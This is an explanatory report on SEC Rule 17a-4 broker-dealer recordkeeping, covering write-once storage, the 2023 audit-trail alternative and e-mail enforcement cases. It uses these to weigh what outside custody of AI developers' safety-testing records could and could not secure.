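# SEC Rule 17a-4 and the outside custody of AI safety records

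## What broker-dealers must record, and why AI developers raise the same question

Rule 17a-4 is a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US securities markets. It sets out how long broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep their business records, in what form, and who must be able to hand them to a regulator. The problem behind the rule is that a regulator investigating a firm's past conduct has to rely largely on records the firm itself made and stored, and a firm with something to hide has reason to tamper with those records, withhold them or avoid making them.

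Developers of advanced AI systems present the same problem. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, debate the results internally, decide what to release, and hold much of the evidence on their own systems. Legislators have only recently begun to require any of this evidence. The long experience with broker-dealers therefore bears on what outside access to an AI developer's safety records would secure and what outsiders would still miss.

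### Broker-dealers and their examiners

The SEC's *Guide to Broker-Dealer Registration* (2008) describes a broker as someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for other people's accounts. A dealer buys and sells securities for its own account as a regular business, for instance by quoting prices at which it will trade with anyone. Someone who only invests their own savings is generally neither a broker nor a dealer.

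Most brokers and dealers must register with the SEC and join a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that supervises its own members. For most firms this is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026), it is a private, not-for-profit membership organisation that the SEC supervises. There were 3,298 registered broker-dealers in August 2025, according to the SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), a filing in which the agency justifies the paperwork that Rule 17a-4 creates. FINRA (2026) counted 3,184 member firms in 2025 and 639,723 registered representatives, the individual brokers who work for them.

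The SEC, self-regulatory organisations and state securities regulators all examine broker-dealers. A self-regulatory organisation generally inspects a new firm's finances within six months of registration and the rest of its compliance within twelve, and the firm must let the SEC inspect its books at any reasonable time. The SEC expanded its recordkeeping rules in *Books and Records Requirements for Brokers and Dealers* (2001), where it gave effective examinations as a main reason for requiring records.

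### The statute and the two rules

The SEC's authority over these records comes from section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (15 U.S.C. § 78q). Subsection (a)(1) requires broker-dealers to make the records the SEC prescribes by rule, keep them for set periods and provide copies. Subsection (b)(1) makes "all records" of those firms subject to reasonable examination by the SEC at any time.

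Because the power to examine covers "all" records, examiners may look at a document that the firm kept even though no rule required it. A firm cannot withhold an awkward memo on the ground that it need not have saved it, although section 17 itself may not have prevented the firm from throwing the memo away a week earlier.

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker-dealer must create. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep those records, requires it to keep certain other documents if they exist, and sets the terms for storing and producing them all. The SEC dates both rules to 1940, although the source notes under their current text cite the Federal Register of December 1948.

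Rule 17a-3, published in the eCFR as *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a firm to make a long list of specific records. The firm must keep a blotter, which is a daily itemised record of every purchase and sale and of all cash received and paid out. It must keep ledgers of its assets, liabilities, income and expenses, and a ledger for each customer's account. For each customer order, even if the trade never happens, it must write a memorandum with the terms, the account, the time the order arrived, the time the firm passed it on, the price, and the people responsible. It must also record written complaints about each employee and what became of each complaint. Every office must keep a list of the people there who can explain its records to an examiner without delay.

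The SEC says in its 2025 filing that any prudent person in the business would keep most of the records that Rule 17a-3 requires anyway. A firm could not operate for long without knowing what it had bought and for whom, so the rule is easier to accept than it looks.

Rule 17a-4 also covers documents that firms are not required to create, the most important of which are communications. Under eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a firm must keep originals of all communications it receives and copies of all it sends, including internal memoranda, if they relate to its "business as such". The rule does not define that phrase, except to include security-based swaps, a class of derivatives. FINRA's *Books and Records* applies the duty to e-mails and instant messages, whether internal or with outsiders, and whether on the firm's own platforms or other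 companies'. If a firm cannot retain a type of electronic message, it may not let its staff use that type for business.

The main periods are these:

| Record | Minimum period |
| --- | --- |
| Blotters, general ledgers, customer account ledgers, records of securities positions | Six years |
| Order memoranda, trade confirmations, complaint records | Three years |
| Communications relating to "business as such" | Three years |
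| Records of the terms on which a customer opened an account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance and supervisory manuals | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm and of any successor |

Firms must keep the records in the first three rows easily accessible for the first two years. The SEC explains the periods longer than three years partly by its own budget, because examiners visit firms only periodically and inquiries take time. A firm that gives up its registration must still preserve its existing records for the rest of each period.

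The SEC estimates that an average broker-dealer spends 254 hours a year on the preservation duties common to all firms, and that each of the 2,424 firms with retail customers spends another 1,623 hours on those customers' records. For a firm with retail customers, the total is close to one employee's working year, which seems bearable for a large firm but less so for a very small one.

Speech shows the difference between the two rules most clearly. If a trader types a remark about an order to a colleague, the firm must keep the message for three years, but if the trader says it aloud across the desk, there is no record for Rule 17a-4 to preserve. The rule does mention telephone calls for firms that also deal in security-based swaps, but the SEC reads it as covering only the recordings that a firm chooses to make.

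American securities regulation also rarely requires a firm to record its reasons. An order memorandum records who did what, when and at what price, but not why, and a firm's reasoning usually survives only because somebody happened to put it in a message. The exceptions are narrow, named situations, and one is close to the concerns of AI safety because it covers a judgement that may later embarrass the firm. When a broker-dealer discovers unauthorised access to customer information, it must keep for three years its written documentation of whether it had to give notice of the breach, including "the basis for any determination made".

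### A model release as an example

An AI safety record is a document or log of what an AI developer tested, found, decided or disputed about a model's risks. An invented case shows what such records might look like.

Suppose an AI developer tests whether its new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The company has promised not to release any model that scores above a set threshold on this test without extra safeguards. On the first run, the model scores above the threshold. An engineer thinks the scoring was too generous to the model and changes it, and on the second run the model scores below the threshold. Some of the staff think the change is reasonable, while others think the company is looking for a reason to release the model. They argue in a chat channel, in comments on a draft report and on a video call that nobody records. A senior manager approves the release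 by e-mail. A year and a half later, something goes wrong, and an authority wants to know what the company knew when it released the model.

The evidence in this case is of several kinds. Software generated the test logs automatically, while the report was written with readers in mind. The chat messages are casual and probably the most candid of the written records. The video call survives only in the participants' memories. At a broker-dealer, the logs would resemble the records that Rule 17a-3 requires a firm to make, and the chat messages would resemble the communications that Rule 17a-4 requires it to keep, but neither rule would cover the call.

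### Three ways for a record to fail

The authority's inquiry could fail because someone altered a record, someone withheld it, or nobody made it. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others, so it is a mistake to treat them as one problem, "transparency", as people often do.

If an employee opens the finished report after the release and replaces the first score with the second, or deletes the first run's logs, that is alteration, because someone has changed or destroyed a true record. FINRA treats alteration, falsification and destruction of required records by broker-dealers as serious violations, but a prohibition does not help much if nobody can detect the change. The remedy is for the company to store the file in a protected form, such as write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting or erasing a record during its retention period.

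Suppose the report is intact but the company does not hand it over. The company may refuse outright, or send a summary and let months go by. It may be bankrupt, with nobody left who knows where the files are. Tamper-proof storage does not solve this problem, because the owner can still deny access. The authority needs a legal power to demand the record and, if the company fails to respond, another person who can access it and has promised to deliver it.

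The video call leaves no file to protect or demand, so even an outsider with complete access to the company's systems would find nothing. The only remedies influence conduct beforehand: a duty to write something down (as with the order memorandum), a ban on channels that the company does not capture, and penalties severe enough that people comply when nobody is looking. Broker-dealers have had such duties for decades, yet the SEC has still fined many of them over business messages that staff sent from personal phones.

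Missing records are also the hardest to notice, but broker-dealers have an advantage over AI developers because every trade involves another party. The blotter must name the person from whom the firm bought or to whom it sold, customers receive confirmations of their trades, and the firm must record any difference it finds when it checks the securities it holds against its books. If someone leaves a trade out, the gap may show up in somebody else's accounts. A test that a developer runs on its own model has no counterparty. An outside evaluator or a computing supplier might hold some trace of it, but nobody routinely checks those traces against the developer's logs.

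The advantage covers transactions but not conversations. If two brokers agree on something in a corridor, they leave no gap in anyone's books, and in that respect they are in the same position as two AI researchers.

An authority that asks for the discussion of the first test run and receives nothing cannot tell at once whether someone deleted the messages, the company is withholding them, or the staff discussed the run aloud and wrote nothing down. Each possibility requires different evidence: a log of deletions, a second route to the files, or testimony from the people who were there.

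### Custody, access and production

Proposals to put records within reach of outsiders can involve custody, access or production. Custody is holding a copy of a record, access is being able to reach and read it, and production is handing it to an authority on request.

In practice, one party can have custody of records while another controls access to them. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) describes firms that keep their records on a cloud provider's servers while retaining control of the recordkeeping system and of access to the records. The provider has custody, yet it may be unable to open a single file. Rule 17a-4 also allows for an unaffiliated person who can access a firm's electronic records and supply them without necessarily storing any. The SEC therefore distinguishes between signed promises about records that someone other than the firm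 holds, on paper or electronically, and signed promises about access to electronic records, whoever holds them.

Paragraph (j) of Rule 17a-4, as published in the eCFR, requires a broker-dealer to promptly furnish the SEC with "legible, true, complete, and current copies" of the records it must preserve, and of any others open to examination. Hiring an outside company to store the records does not relieve the firm of its responsibility for them.

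Producing records for examiners does not make them public. Records under Rule 17a-4 are available only to the examination staffs of the SEC, the states and the self-regulatory organisations, and the SEC generally does not publish what its examinations produce, subject to freedom of information law. This is relevant to AI developers, whose test results may contain trade secrets or, in the case of biological weapons, details that nobody should publish. A developer may therefore have good reason to withhold the results from the public but not from an examiner.

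In the release example, a cloud company might hold every log of both test runs but be unable to read them. An outside evaluator might have read the logs on the developer's system but kept no copy, and might have no duty to tell an authority anything. An authority that demanded the logs would still have only the developer to ask for them.

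## 1939 to 2019: from paper files to write-once storage

Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 probably date from 1939, although the SEC's 2025 filing gives 1940. The SEC's *Rule 17a-4 Supporting Statement* (2016) gives 1939, and a companion SEC filing on Rule 17a-3 cites a numbered release of 13 November 1939. The Federal Register text of December 1948 was probably a republication.

For about thirty years, firms could meet the rules only on paper. The SEC allowed microfilm in 1970, and in 1979 its staff also allowed microfiche (flat sheets of film). This history comes from a staff letter of 18 June 1993. FINRA's *SEC Permits Use of Optical Storage Technology for Records Retention* (1993), a notice issued when FINRA was still the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), reprints the letter in full.

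The staff were answering the Securities Industry Association (SIA), a trade group, which had asked in May 1992 to store records on optical disks. The SIA expected that giving up microfilm would save a medium-sized firm $250,000 a year on space, equipment and materials, and a large firm more than $1.6 million. A laser burns a pattern into a metal film on the disk, and a weaker laser later reads the pattern from the way the surface reflects light. Nobody can undo the burn without detection, so the disk is physically write-once. The industry calls such storage WORM, for "write once, read many".

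The SIA admitted that manufacturers had not settled on common standards, so an examiner's equipment might be unable to read a firm's disks. The SIA therefore proposed its own conditions, and the staff agreed not to recommend enforcement action against firms that met similar ones. The industry had asked for write-once storage, though it later complained about it.

### Why the SEC distrusted editable files

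The SEC proposed a formal amendment in July 1993, received 13 comment letters and adopted the final text in February 1997. Several commenters objected that the proposal described only one laser technique, and a few wanted the rule to allow optical tape or other media as well. In the adopting release, the SEC (1997) replaced the named technology with a general standard that let a firm use any digital storage that kept its records exclusively in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format" and met the other conditions.

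The SEC wrote little about ordinary computer files in the release and seems to have taken their weakness for granted. It wanted records to be permanent, reliable and easy to reach, with safeguards against manipulation and erasure. A file on a normal magnetic disk has no such safeguards. If a clerk opens an order record, changes the time from 10:40 to 10:20 and saves it, the file may look as though it had always read 10:20, whereas the same change to a paper ticket may leave a scratch or a different ink.

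The SEC noted that an image of a paper record, on disk or film, makes it harder to detect that someone altered the handwriting before making the image. For this reason, its staff did not allow order tickets to be stored on optical disks in 1993. The SEC dropped that restriction in 1997, partly because its experience with microfilm since 1970 had been good and partly because many of the larger firms entered most orders electronically, without handwritten tickets. It reserved the right to revisit the question. Its staff still wanted certain penny-stock documents kept on paper, such as the customer's manually signed acknowledgement of the risks.

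The industry later complained that paper never had to meet a comparable test. In a February 2003 letter to the SEC's heads of examinations and enforcement, the SIA (2003) argued that Congress had tried to end this unequal treatment with the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act. Under that law, an electronic record satisfies a retention requirement if it is accurate and accessible, though agencies have some room to interpret this for their own rules.

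The complaint has some merit, because a firm can retype a memo and shred the original without leaving a trace. But altering ten thousand paper tickets takes many people, any of whom might tell someone, while one person may be able to alter as many database entries in a few minutes. That seems a fair reason to treat paper and electronic records differently, though it doesn't show that a write-once format was the only reasonable solution.

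### The conditions of 1997

The format was one of several conditions the SEC set for electronic storage. The SEC did not explain each condition separately, so some of the purposes in the right-hand column are inferences from the wording.

| Condition | What the firm had to do | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write-once format | Keep records only in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase | Later changes |
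| Automatic verification | Use a system that checks the quality and accuracy of its own recording | Disks that turn out to be blank or faulty |
| Serial numbers | Number the original disks and any duplicates | Missing or substituted disks |
| Time-dates | Put a date and time on the stored information for the whole retention period | Doubt about when the firm stored a record |
| Duplicate | Keep a second copy apart from the original | Fire, loss and deliberate destruction |
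| Indexes | Index all copies accurately and store a duplicate index separately | Records that exist but that nobody can find |
| Audit system | Account for every entry of a record and every change to one | Doubt about who put a record there |
| Display and download | Be able to show records at once and copy them to another permitted medium | Examiners who cannot read the firm's format |
| Advance notice | Tell the examining authority before using electronic storage, and 90 days before if it is not an optical disk | Technology new to the examiners |

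Under this last condition, the examining authority (the self-regulatory organisation responsible for examining the firm) received a warning but no independent test of the equipment. The firm had to supply a statement that the storage met the SEC's conditions, and could write it itself or get one from the vendor or another expert. According to NASD's *SEC Rule 17a-4 (f)(2)(i)* (2003), the SEC's staff also accepted a statement from the firm's parent company or an affiliate.

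The SEC had proposed that the duplicate be a second optical disk, but the final rule allowed a copy on any permitted medium, including paper. A firm could also wait until its disk was full before copying it, provided that it kept the same data on paper or film in the meantime.

The SEC also narrowed the audit system. The proposal covered all access to stored records, and commenters asked whether they would have to log everyone who could open a disk. The SEC decided that a firm needed to account only for entries and additions, because someone who can read a record but not change it doesn't threaten its integrity. It expected the log to include the names of the people who entered or changed records, and required firms to keep the log as long as the records themselves. This makes sense as a defence against tampering, but the log doesn't show which managers had seen a warning, which investigators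 often want to know. It is also much weaker than the audit-trail system that the SEC has permitted since 2023, which can recreate an original record after someone changes it.

Two further conditions covered firms that could not or would not open their own records. The firm had to keep its file formats and access information ready for regulators or place them in escrow, and an outsider had to promise to download the records if the firm failed to. The 2011 eCFR text still contained all these conditions, nearly word for word.

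### The e-mails that five firms lost

In the same 1997 release, the SEC addressed e-mail, which many firms were unsure how to treat. It ruled that a firm had to keep an e-mail, internal or external, only if its content related to the firm's "business as such". This still required firms to keep a great many messages at a time when some had no working system for keeping any.

On 3 December 2002 the SEC (2002) settled with five broker-dealers over how they had kept e-mail from 1999 to at least 2001: Deutsche Bank Securities, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Salomon Smith Barney and U.S. Bancorp Piper Jaffray. Some had copied their e-mail onto backup tapes meant for disaster recovery, then discarded or recorded over the tapes, often within a year, although the rule required them to keep e-mail for three. Some relied on employees to save messages on their own computers, and in some instances the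 firm erased the hard drive when the employee left. Surviving messages were often scattered across tapes and drives in no particular order.

The firms paid $1.65 million each, $8.25 million in total, split equally among the US Treasury, the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange. Each also accepted a censure and promised to review its procedures and put proper systems in place within 90 days. The firms neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC called the violations wilful, which in this order means only that a firm intended the act, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule. The SEC did not find that anyone had destroyed e-mails to hide something.

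The write-once requirement was five years old by then, but it had not prevented the losses because it protects only what a firm puts into write-once storage. Regulators learned of the losses during investigations, when the firms could not supply their e-mail. Without those investigations, the firms might have kept recycling the tapes for years.

### From burned disks to software

The storage analyst Patrick Gordon said in Computerworld's *Financial firms seek revision WORM archiving rule* that very few vendors still sold write-once devices, which left many brokerages with unsupported systems. Vendors had begun to offer ordinary magnetic disks with built-in controls that blocked changes, and firms asked the SEC whether these would satisfy the rule.

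The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003), an interpretation published that May, allowed firms to use rewriteable disks if integrated hardware and software codes prevented anyone from overwriting, erasing or altering a record during its retention period. In the systems that vendors described, nobody could switch these codes off. Once the retention period ended, the firm could delete the record and reuse the space, which is impossible with a write-once disk.

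The SEC wanted the record itself to survive, so it did not accept systems that only make tampering less likely. Passwords and approval procedures fall into this group, since anyone with the right password can still delete the file. So does a digital fingerprint, a short code that software computes from a record's contents. If someone changes the record, the code no longer matches. That mismatch would be useful evidence of tampering, especially if somebody outside the firm held the fingerprint, but an examiner could not use it to recover the original contents.

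Because the 2003 text referred to hardware and software together, firms asked whether software alone could satisfy the rule. In September 2019, in a release on records for swap dealers, the SEC said that software alone could do so if it prevented changes for the whole retention period. The SEC (2021) later recounted these steps and explained that it had intended the 1997 conditions to be technology-neutral but had been guided by the optical disks of the time.

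From 1997 to 2019, the standard remained that nobody could be able to change the record. Checking compliance became harder with software locks, because an examiner can see that a disk is write-once but has to trust a lock's code, the vendor who wrote it and whoever controls the machine it runs on.

### One e-mail from capture to expiry

In an invented example of where this trust is needed, a trader at a broker-dealer e-mails a customer about the price of a bond on 3 March 2014. The firm's mail server copies the message to the archive as it goes out, before the trader can delete it. A mail administrator in the IT department decides whose mailboxes the server copies. If the administrator leaves out the trader's mailbox, the archive never receives the message, and no later safeguard can preserve it.

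This time the mailbox is on the list, so the archive stores the message with a retention period of three years, verifies the recording and logs the entry, and the firm keeps a duplicate elsewhere. The control codes then block any command to change or delete the message, whoever gives it. But the archive's administrator still sets how long each type of message stays locked. If the administrator types three months instead of three years, the archive will lock the message for three months and allow its deletion in June. The SEC saw this danger in 2003 and said that senior management should approve the settings. It also thought it prudent for a system to permanently keep any record that arrived without a retention period.

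The message should be kept until 3 March 2017, but the archive relies on a clock to determine when that date arrives. An administrator who could set the clock forward to 2018, or shorten the message's retention period after it was stored, might be able to delete it in 2015. Although the SEC did not mention clocks, it described systems that block deletion by any kind of intervention until the period ends, which would seem to rule out both methods.

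In January 2017 the firm receives a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, that covers the trader's messages. Its lawyers must now place a legal hold on them, an instruction to keep records beyond their normal period for an investigation or lawsuit. The SEC required storage systems to allow holds and firms to take appropriate steps, but a hold is not automatic, so someone has to work out which messages the subpoena covers and tell the archive's administrator. If nobody does so by 3 March, the lock expires and the firm can delete evidence that it has a legal duty to keep.

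The lawyers lift the hold in 2019, when the case ends. The firm may then delete both copies or keep them.

In 2003 the SEC left open who should hold the administrator rights to choose the mailboxes, set the retention periods, and apply and lift holds. The people who do this may all work for the broker-dealer, and at a small firm they may be one person. An outside record keeper would normally act on the firm's instructions, which limits how much hiring one changes. A good three-year lock binds everyone until it expires, but the firm's own staff decide what goes into the archive and how long the lock lasts.

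### The cases of 2006 and 2016

In May 2006 Morgan Stanley, one of the five firms of 2002, agreed to pay $15 million to settle new SEC charges over e-mail. The SEC said that between December 2000 and July 2005 the firm had failed to produce tens of thousands of e-mails it wanted for investigations into share offerings and research analysts. It also said the firm had not searched diligently for backup tapes that held relevant messages, had recorded over other tapes, and had misstated how complete its production was. Morgan Stanley settled without admitting or denying the charges.

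Part of that case involved the destruction of records, as in the 2002 case. The rest involved messages that the SEC did not receive even though they existed on tapes. A write-once format would not have helped with those messages, because the tapes needed an index and somebody with a reason to search them.

In December 2016 FINRA fined twelve firms a total of $14.4 million because they had not kept electronic records in write-once form, in most cases for long periods. At some of the firms the failure affected hundreds of millions of records. FINRA did not have to show that anyone had changed a record, since the format itself is required. Fining the firms without that proof is defensible because FINRA might never have been able to tell if someone had changed a record on an unprotected system.

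Nineteen years after the SEC adopted the standard, twelve firms were violating it on a large scale. Either the rule was hard to follow or examiners seldom checked, and probably both. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the average broker-dealer spent about $5,000 a year storing the records Rule 17a-4 covers, which suggests that cost was not the main obstacle for most firms. But that average is a poor guide to costs at a bank with hundreds of systems, some of them older than the rule.

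### What a locked record proves

A record in properly run write-once storage is good evidence that nobody has changed it since the firm stored it, but much weaker evidence that its contents are true. It also cannot show that the firm stored the first version, or everything it should have stored.

Bernard Madoff's firm is the obvious example of false entries, which write-once storage would have preserved unchanged. Madoff, who pleaded guilty to fraud in March 2009, ran a registered broker-dealer and told thousands of customers that he was investing their money in shares and options, but the trades were fictitious. His staff looked up past prices, picked ones that would have produced the returns he had promised, and printed trade confirmations and account statements to match.

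Write-once storage might have made the fraud harder, because the staff needed to know how prices had moved before they invented the trades. They couldn't have done that if they had been forced to lock a blotter at the end of every trading day. But someone would have had to compare the storage dates with the trade dates, and the staff could still have invented trades with less impressive returns. A better check was to compare the firm's records with those of the depository and the trading partners, who should have had matching records. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency's staff had never verified the trading with an independent third party.

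A more ordinary problem is that documents can be edited before they are captured. The 1997 text refers to records that a firm "immediately" produces or reproduces on electronic media, so a firm should not keep a document editable for weeks and then lock whichever version it prefers. Automatic copying nearly eliminates this problem for e-mail, but a document that passes through several drafts may not become a record at any obvious moment. In the earlier example of an AI developer that tests its model twice, automatically storing the logs from each run would preserve both scores. If the developer locks only the finished report, the archive may accurately preserve a report that omits the first score.

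The format offers almost no protection against omissions. An examiner can tell from the serial numbers that disk 41 is missing, but not that a message never reached any disk, and the audit log covers only what somebody entered. To find a missing message, the examiner has to compare the archive with something outside it, such as the mail server's count of messages sent or a customer's copy of the message.

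## 2017 to 2023: the audit-trail alternative

Until 2023, a broker-dealer that kept its records electronically had to use write-once storage. The SEC relaxed this requirement after another federal regulator dropped its own version and the securities industry asked the SEC to do the same.

### The CFTC gives up write-once storage

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets and most swaps. It began requiring write-once storage in 1999 and dropped the requirement in May 2017. The CFTC (2017) instead told firms to set up "appropriate systems and controls" to ensure that their electronic records were authentic and reliable. It also stopped requiring them to hire an outside technical consultant with access to those records. All sixteen comment letters supported the general aim. The CFTC expected firms to save money, but no commenters supplied cost data.

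The new wording is stricter than it sounds. The CFTC defined a record to include any correction to it and the data on how and when somebody created or modified it, and said that firms must still maintain a comprehensive audit trail. But it dropped data on who changed or opened a record, which the proposed definition had covered where relevant. It also told firms they need not keep versions from before a document became a required record, such as the drafts of a contract under negotiation.

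### The petition of November 2017

Six months later, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the successor to the SIA, asked the SEC for similar treatment. In its *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Exchange Act Rule 17a-4(f)* (2017), which four other trade associations signed, SIFMA pointed out that broker-dealers were now the only regulated financial firms in the country with a write-once requirement. In 2001, the SEC had declined to impose one on investment funds and advisers because it had seen no significant problems with altered records there. SIFMA objected that the SEC had given no evidence that broker-dealers had more such problems. It added that firms under both regulators gained little from the CFTC's change, since those that stored securities and futures records together still had to keep them all in write-once form.

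SIFMA's main complaint was that the locked copies were nearly useless. The associations' press release, SIFMA's *Associations Request SEC Modernize Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, said that no firm would use write-once storage without the rule. This seems exaggerated for e-mail, because a locked copy of an e-mail is complete, and the petition itself called write-once storage standard for e-mail. The complaint is much stronger for databases. A trading database may change several times a second, and a firm can lock only a snapshot of it. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Exchange Act Rule 17a-4(f)* (2018), an addendum that the SEC's staff had requested, says that a firm cannot rebuild the database from that snapshot, even as it stood when the snapshot was taken.

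The cost claims are harder to assess. The SIFMA petition put a large firm's average cost at about $10 million to install a write-once system and $1.2 million a year to maintain it. The 2018 addendum reported an anonymous survey of 25 member firms, 16 of which had installed a new system in the previous three years. In the survey, a system cost just over $6 million on average and took 20 months to install, and compliance then cost nearly $4 million a year. Over ten years, the petition's figures add up to $22 million and the survey's to about $46 million, and SIFMA did not reconcile the two.

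Costs also varied widely among the surveyed firms, which the average doesn't show. Several respondents had paid more than $25 million, and one had paid $39 million. If "several" means at least three, including the firm that paid $39 million, the other 13 firms paid less than $2 million each on average. Even that is far above the SEC's 2016 estimate of $5,000 a year for the average broker-dealer, but SIFMA probably heard mostly from large firms. In December 2021, by the SEC's count, 1,589 of the 3,508 registered broker-dealers had total assets of less than $1 million.

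### How examiners used the locked copies

The SEC responded to the petition in November 2021 by proposing to keep write-once storage as an option and add a second, which would let a firm change its records if it could always re-create the originals. It adopted the amendments in October 2022.

In the adopting release, the SEC largely accepted the industry's account of how firms worked. Broker-dealers had told SEC staff that they did business on live systems, which they updated constantly, and that their write-once archives were static and harder to use. American Funds Distributors described moving records from the systems its staff worked with to a less convenient one, purely to satisfy the rule. When regulators asked for records, firms generally took them from the live systems. The SEC acknowledged that its staff did not usually ask for the archived copies unless they suspected that someone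 had altered a record.

The evidence for this is mostly testimony from firms that wanted the rule changed, although the SEC could check what they said about its staff. The SEC admitted that it had no data on how many broker-dealers ran duplicate systems, so it could not say how common the problem was.

The old arrangement also had a weakness, because examiners normally worked from the live system rather than the locked copy. If a trader changed the time on an order in the live system after the archive had captured it, an examiner would see the false time and have no reason to ask for the locked copy. The examiner could use the archive to prove the alteration, but only after something else had raised suspicion. Knowing that a locked copy existed may have deterred some people from tampering, though the SEC offered no evidence of this.

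### The four parts of the audit trail

The amended rule took effect on 3 January 2023, with a compliance date of 3 May. The same release allowed a designated executive officer to sign an undertaking that previously had to be signed by an outsider, and added an undertaking suited to the role of cloud providers.

A firm may now use either kind of storage, or both. The SEC suggested, for example, that a firm might keep e-mail in write-once storage and other records in an audit-trail system. It considered abolishing the write-once option but concluded that forcing every firm to upgrade could burden small and medium-sized firms the most.

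Under paragraph (f)(2)(i)(A), as published in the eCFR, an audit-trail system must keep a complete, time-stamped trail for as long as the firm has to keep the record. The trail must include:

1. every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it;
2. the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record;
3. the identity of the individual who took the action, if applicable;
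4. any other information needed to keep the trail secure, to ensure that the record is authentic, and to re-create the original after a change or deletion.

The rule includes the words "if applicable" because software often changes records automatically. When a person makes the change, the SEC accepts a unique code in place of a name.

In an invented example, a trader with the user code T14 enters a customer's order at 09:00. The customer wants to buy 500 shares at no more than $20 each. At 11:00 a supervisor, S03, changes the quantity to 300, and at 15:00 S03 deletes the order memorandum altogether. The log might look like this:

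| Time | Action | User | Content the log preserves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | Created | T14 | The full entry: buy 500 shares, limit $20 |
| 11:00 | Quantity changed | S03 | Old value 500, new value 300 |
| 15:00 | Deleted | S03 | The entry as it then stood: buy 300 shares, limit $20 |

The next day, an examiner looks for the order in the live system and finds nothing. The firm can work backwards through the log. It restores the entry that S03 deleted, which gives an order for 300 shares, and then reverses the 11:00 change, which gives 500. The 09:00 entry should also show 500. If it doesn't, someone may have tampered with the log.

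If the log recorded only that S03 changed the quantity at 11:00 and deleted the record at 15:00, nobody could recover the figure of 500 from it. The firm would then fail the fourth requirement, even though the log identified the right person and times. Many ordinary activity logs may have this defect. SIFMA told the SEC that firms can generally show who made a change and when, but cannot always reproduce every version of a record that has changed several times.

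The firm must be able to rebuild the memorandum throughout its three-year retention period, even though it disappeared from the live system on the first afternoon. The rule does not require the log to include a reason for the change. S03 may have corrected a typing error or concealed a mishandled order, and an examiner would have to find out which by other means.

### Why drafts fall outside the trail

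The SEC's proposal would have required firms to be able to re-create "interim iterations" of a record as well as the original. RegEd, a compliance software company, asked when the audit trail had to begin and gave the example of a draft blotter that never became an official record of the firm.

The SEC replied that the audit trail covers only the final records that its rules require, and it deleted the phrase. In its example, a firm's system may update trading data all day, but the trail applies only to the finished daily blotter. If a clerk enters a wrong figure in the working data at 10:00 and corrects it at 10:05, the firm therefore does not have to be able to recreate the wrong figure.

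It makes sense that a storage rule should not create new duties to keep documents, but this means the "original" is the first version that the rules require, which may not be the first version anyone wrote. For a blotter, the required version is the one at the end of the day, but the author of a report, such as the AI developer's test report, may be able to rewrite it many times before the audit trail begins. If the author e-mails a draft to a colleague, the firm may have to keep it as a communication, but a draft that two people edit in a shared document could be lost.

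### Why the SEC rejected general principles

Several commenters still preferred the petition's approach. The Financial Services Institute, one of the associations behind the petition, argued that the audit trail was not neutral between technologies and would make it harder for firms to adopt new ones.

The SEC replied that its requirement had a "specific and testable outcome", namely that the firm can produce the original version of a modified or deleted record. An examiner could ask a firm to change a sample record, delete it and restore the original. A requirement for "appropriate systems and controls" would have no comparable test, because the examiner would have to judge whether the firm's arrangements were good enough. The SEC also doubted that the phrase would add anything to the existing rules, since a firm that loses or overwrites a required record already violates its duties to preserve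 and produce records.

The SEC conceded that firms also regulated by the CFTC would face two different standards. About 40 broker-dealers were also registered with the CFTC as futures commission merchants, which handle customers' futures orders. That is about one in ninety broker-dealers, though some of the 40 are probably very large.

The SEC slightly overstated the contrast with the CFTC's rule, because the CFTC also expected an audit trail. But SIFMA had asked for less than the CFTC required. The draft rule attached to SIFMA's petition copied the CFTC's language on systems and controls but left out its definition of a record, the part that covers changes. SIFMA's draft would not have expressly required firms to log alterations, so the SEC was right to reject it.

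When a firm successfully rebuilds a sample record for the SEC's test, the examiner learns that the system works in ordinary use, but not whether someone previously switched off the log for an hour.

### An insider with administrator rights

The SEC designed the audit trail to give "the same level of protection" as write-once storage. It plausibly does so against ordinary users, who can change records only through software that logs what they do. Equal protection against system administrators is doubtful, because they may be able to change the underlying data directly or alter the log.

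The table compares the two systems, assuming that the write-once lock applies to administrators too, as the SEC's interpretations require. The comparison is based on how the systems work, not on tests or known incidents.

| What the administrator does | Write-once storage | Audit-trail system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes or deletes a stored record in the normal way | The lock prevents it | The log captures it, and the firm can rebuild the original |
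| Changes the underlying data directly | The lock should prevent it | The log may miss it |
| Alters or erases the log | The record survives, though evidence of who entered it may not | The firm may lose both the original and the evidence of the change |
| Keeps a record out of the system | No protection | No protection |
| Enters a false record at the start | The system preserves the false record | The system preserves the false record |

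Write-once storage is therefore better protection against a determined administrator. The audit trail has an advantage in routine examinations, because firms can now apply it to the live systems from which examiners usually get their data. An examiner can also ask for a record and its audit trail in a format that common software can read. In the earlier case of the trader who changed the time on an order, the examiner could see the change without any prior suspicion.

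A firm that moves everything to an audit-trail system may get rid of its locked archive once the old records expire. If examiners later suspect that someone altered a record, they will have no locked copy to compare it with and will have to rely on the audit trail.

### Who guards the log

The rule does not specify who should control the log. The storage conditions in the eCFR text do not require a firm to keep the log apart from the records, put it in write-once storage, give it to a different administrator or send a copy to anyone outside the firm. An administrator who deleted the log entries in the example would break the rule, which requires a "complete" trail, but the firm might never find out. Only the general wording about security and authenticity in the fourth requirement bears on the log's protection, and it is not much more specific than the CFTC language that the SEC had rejected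 as untestable.

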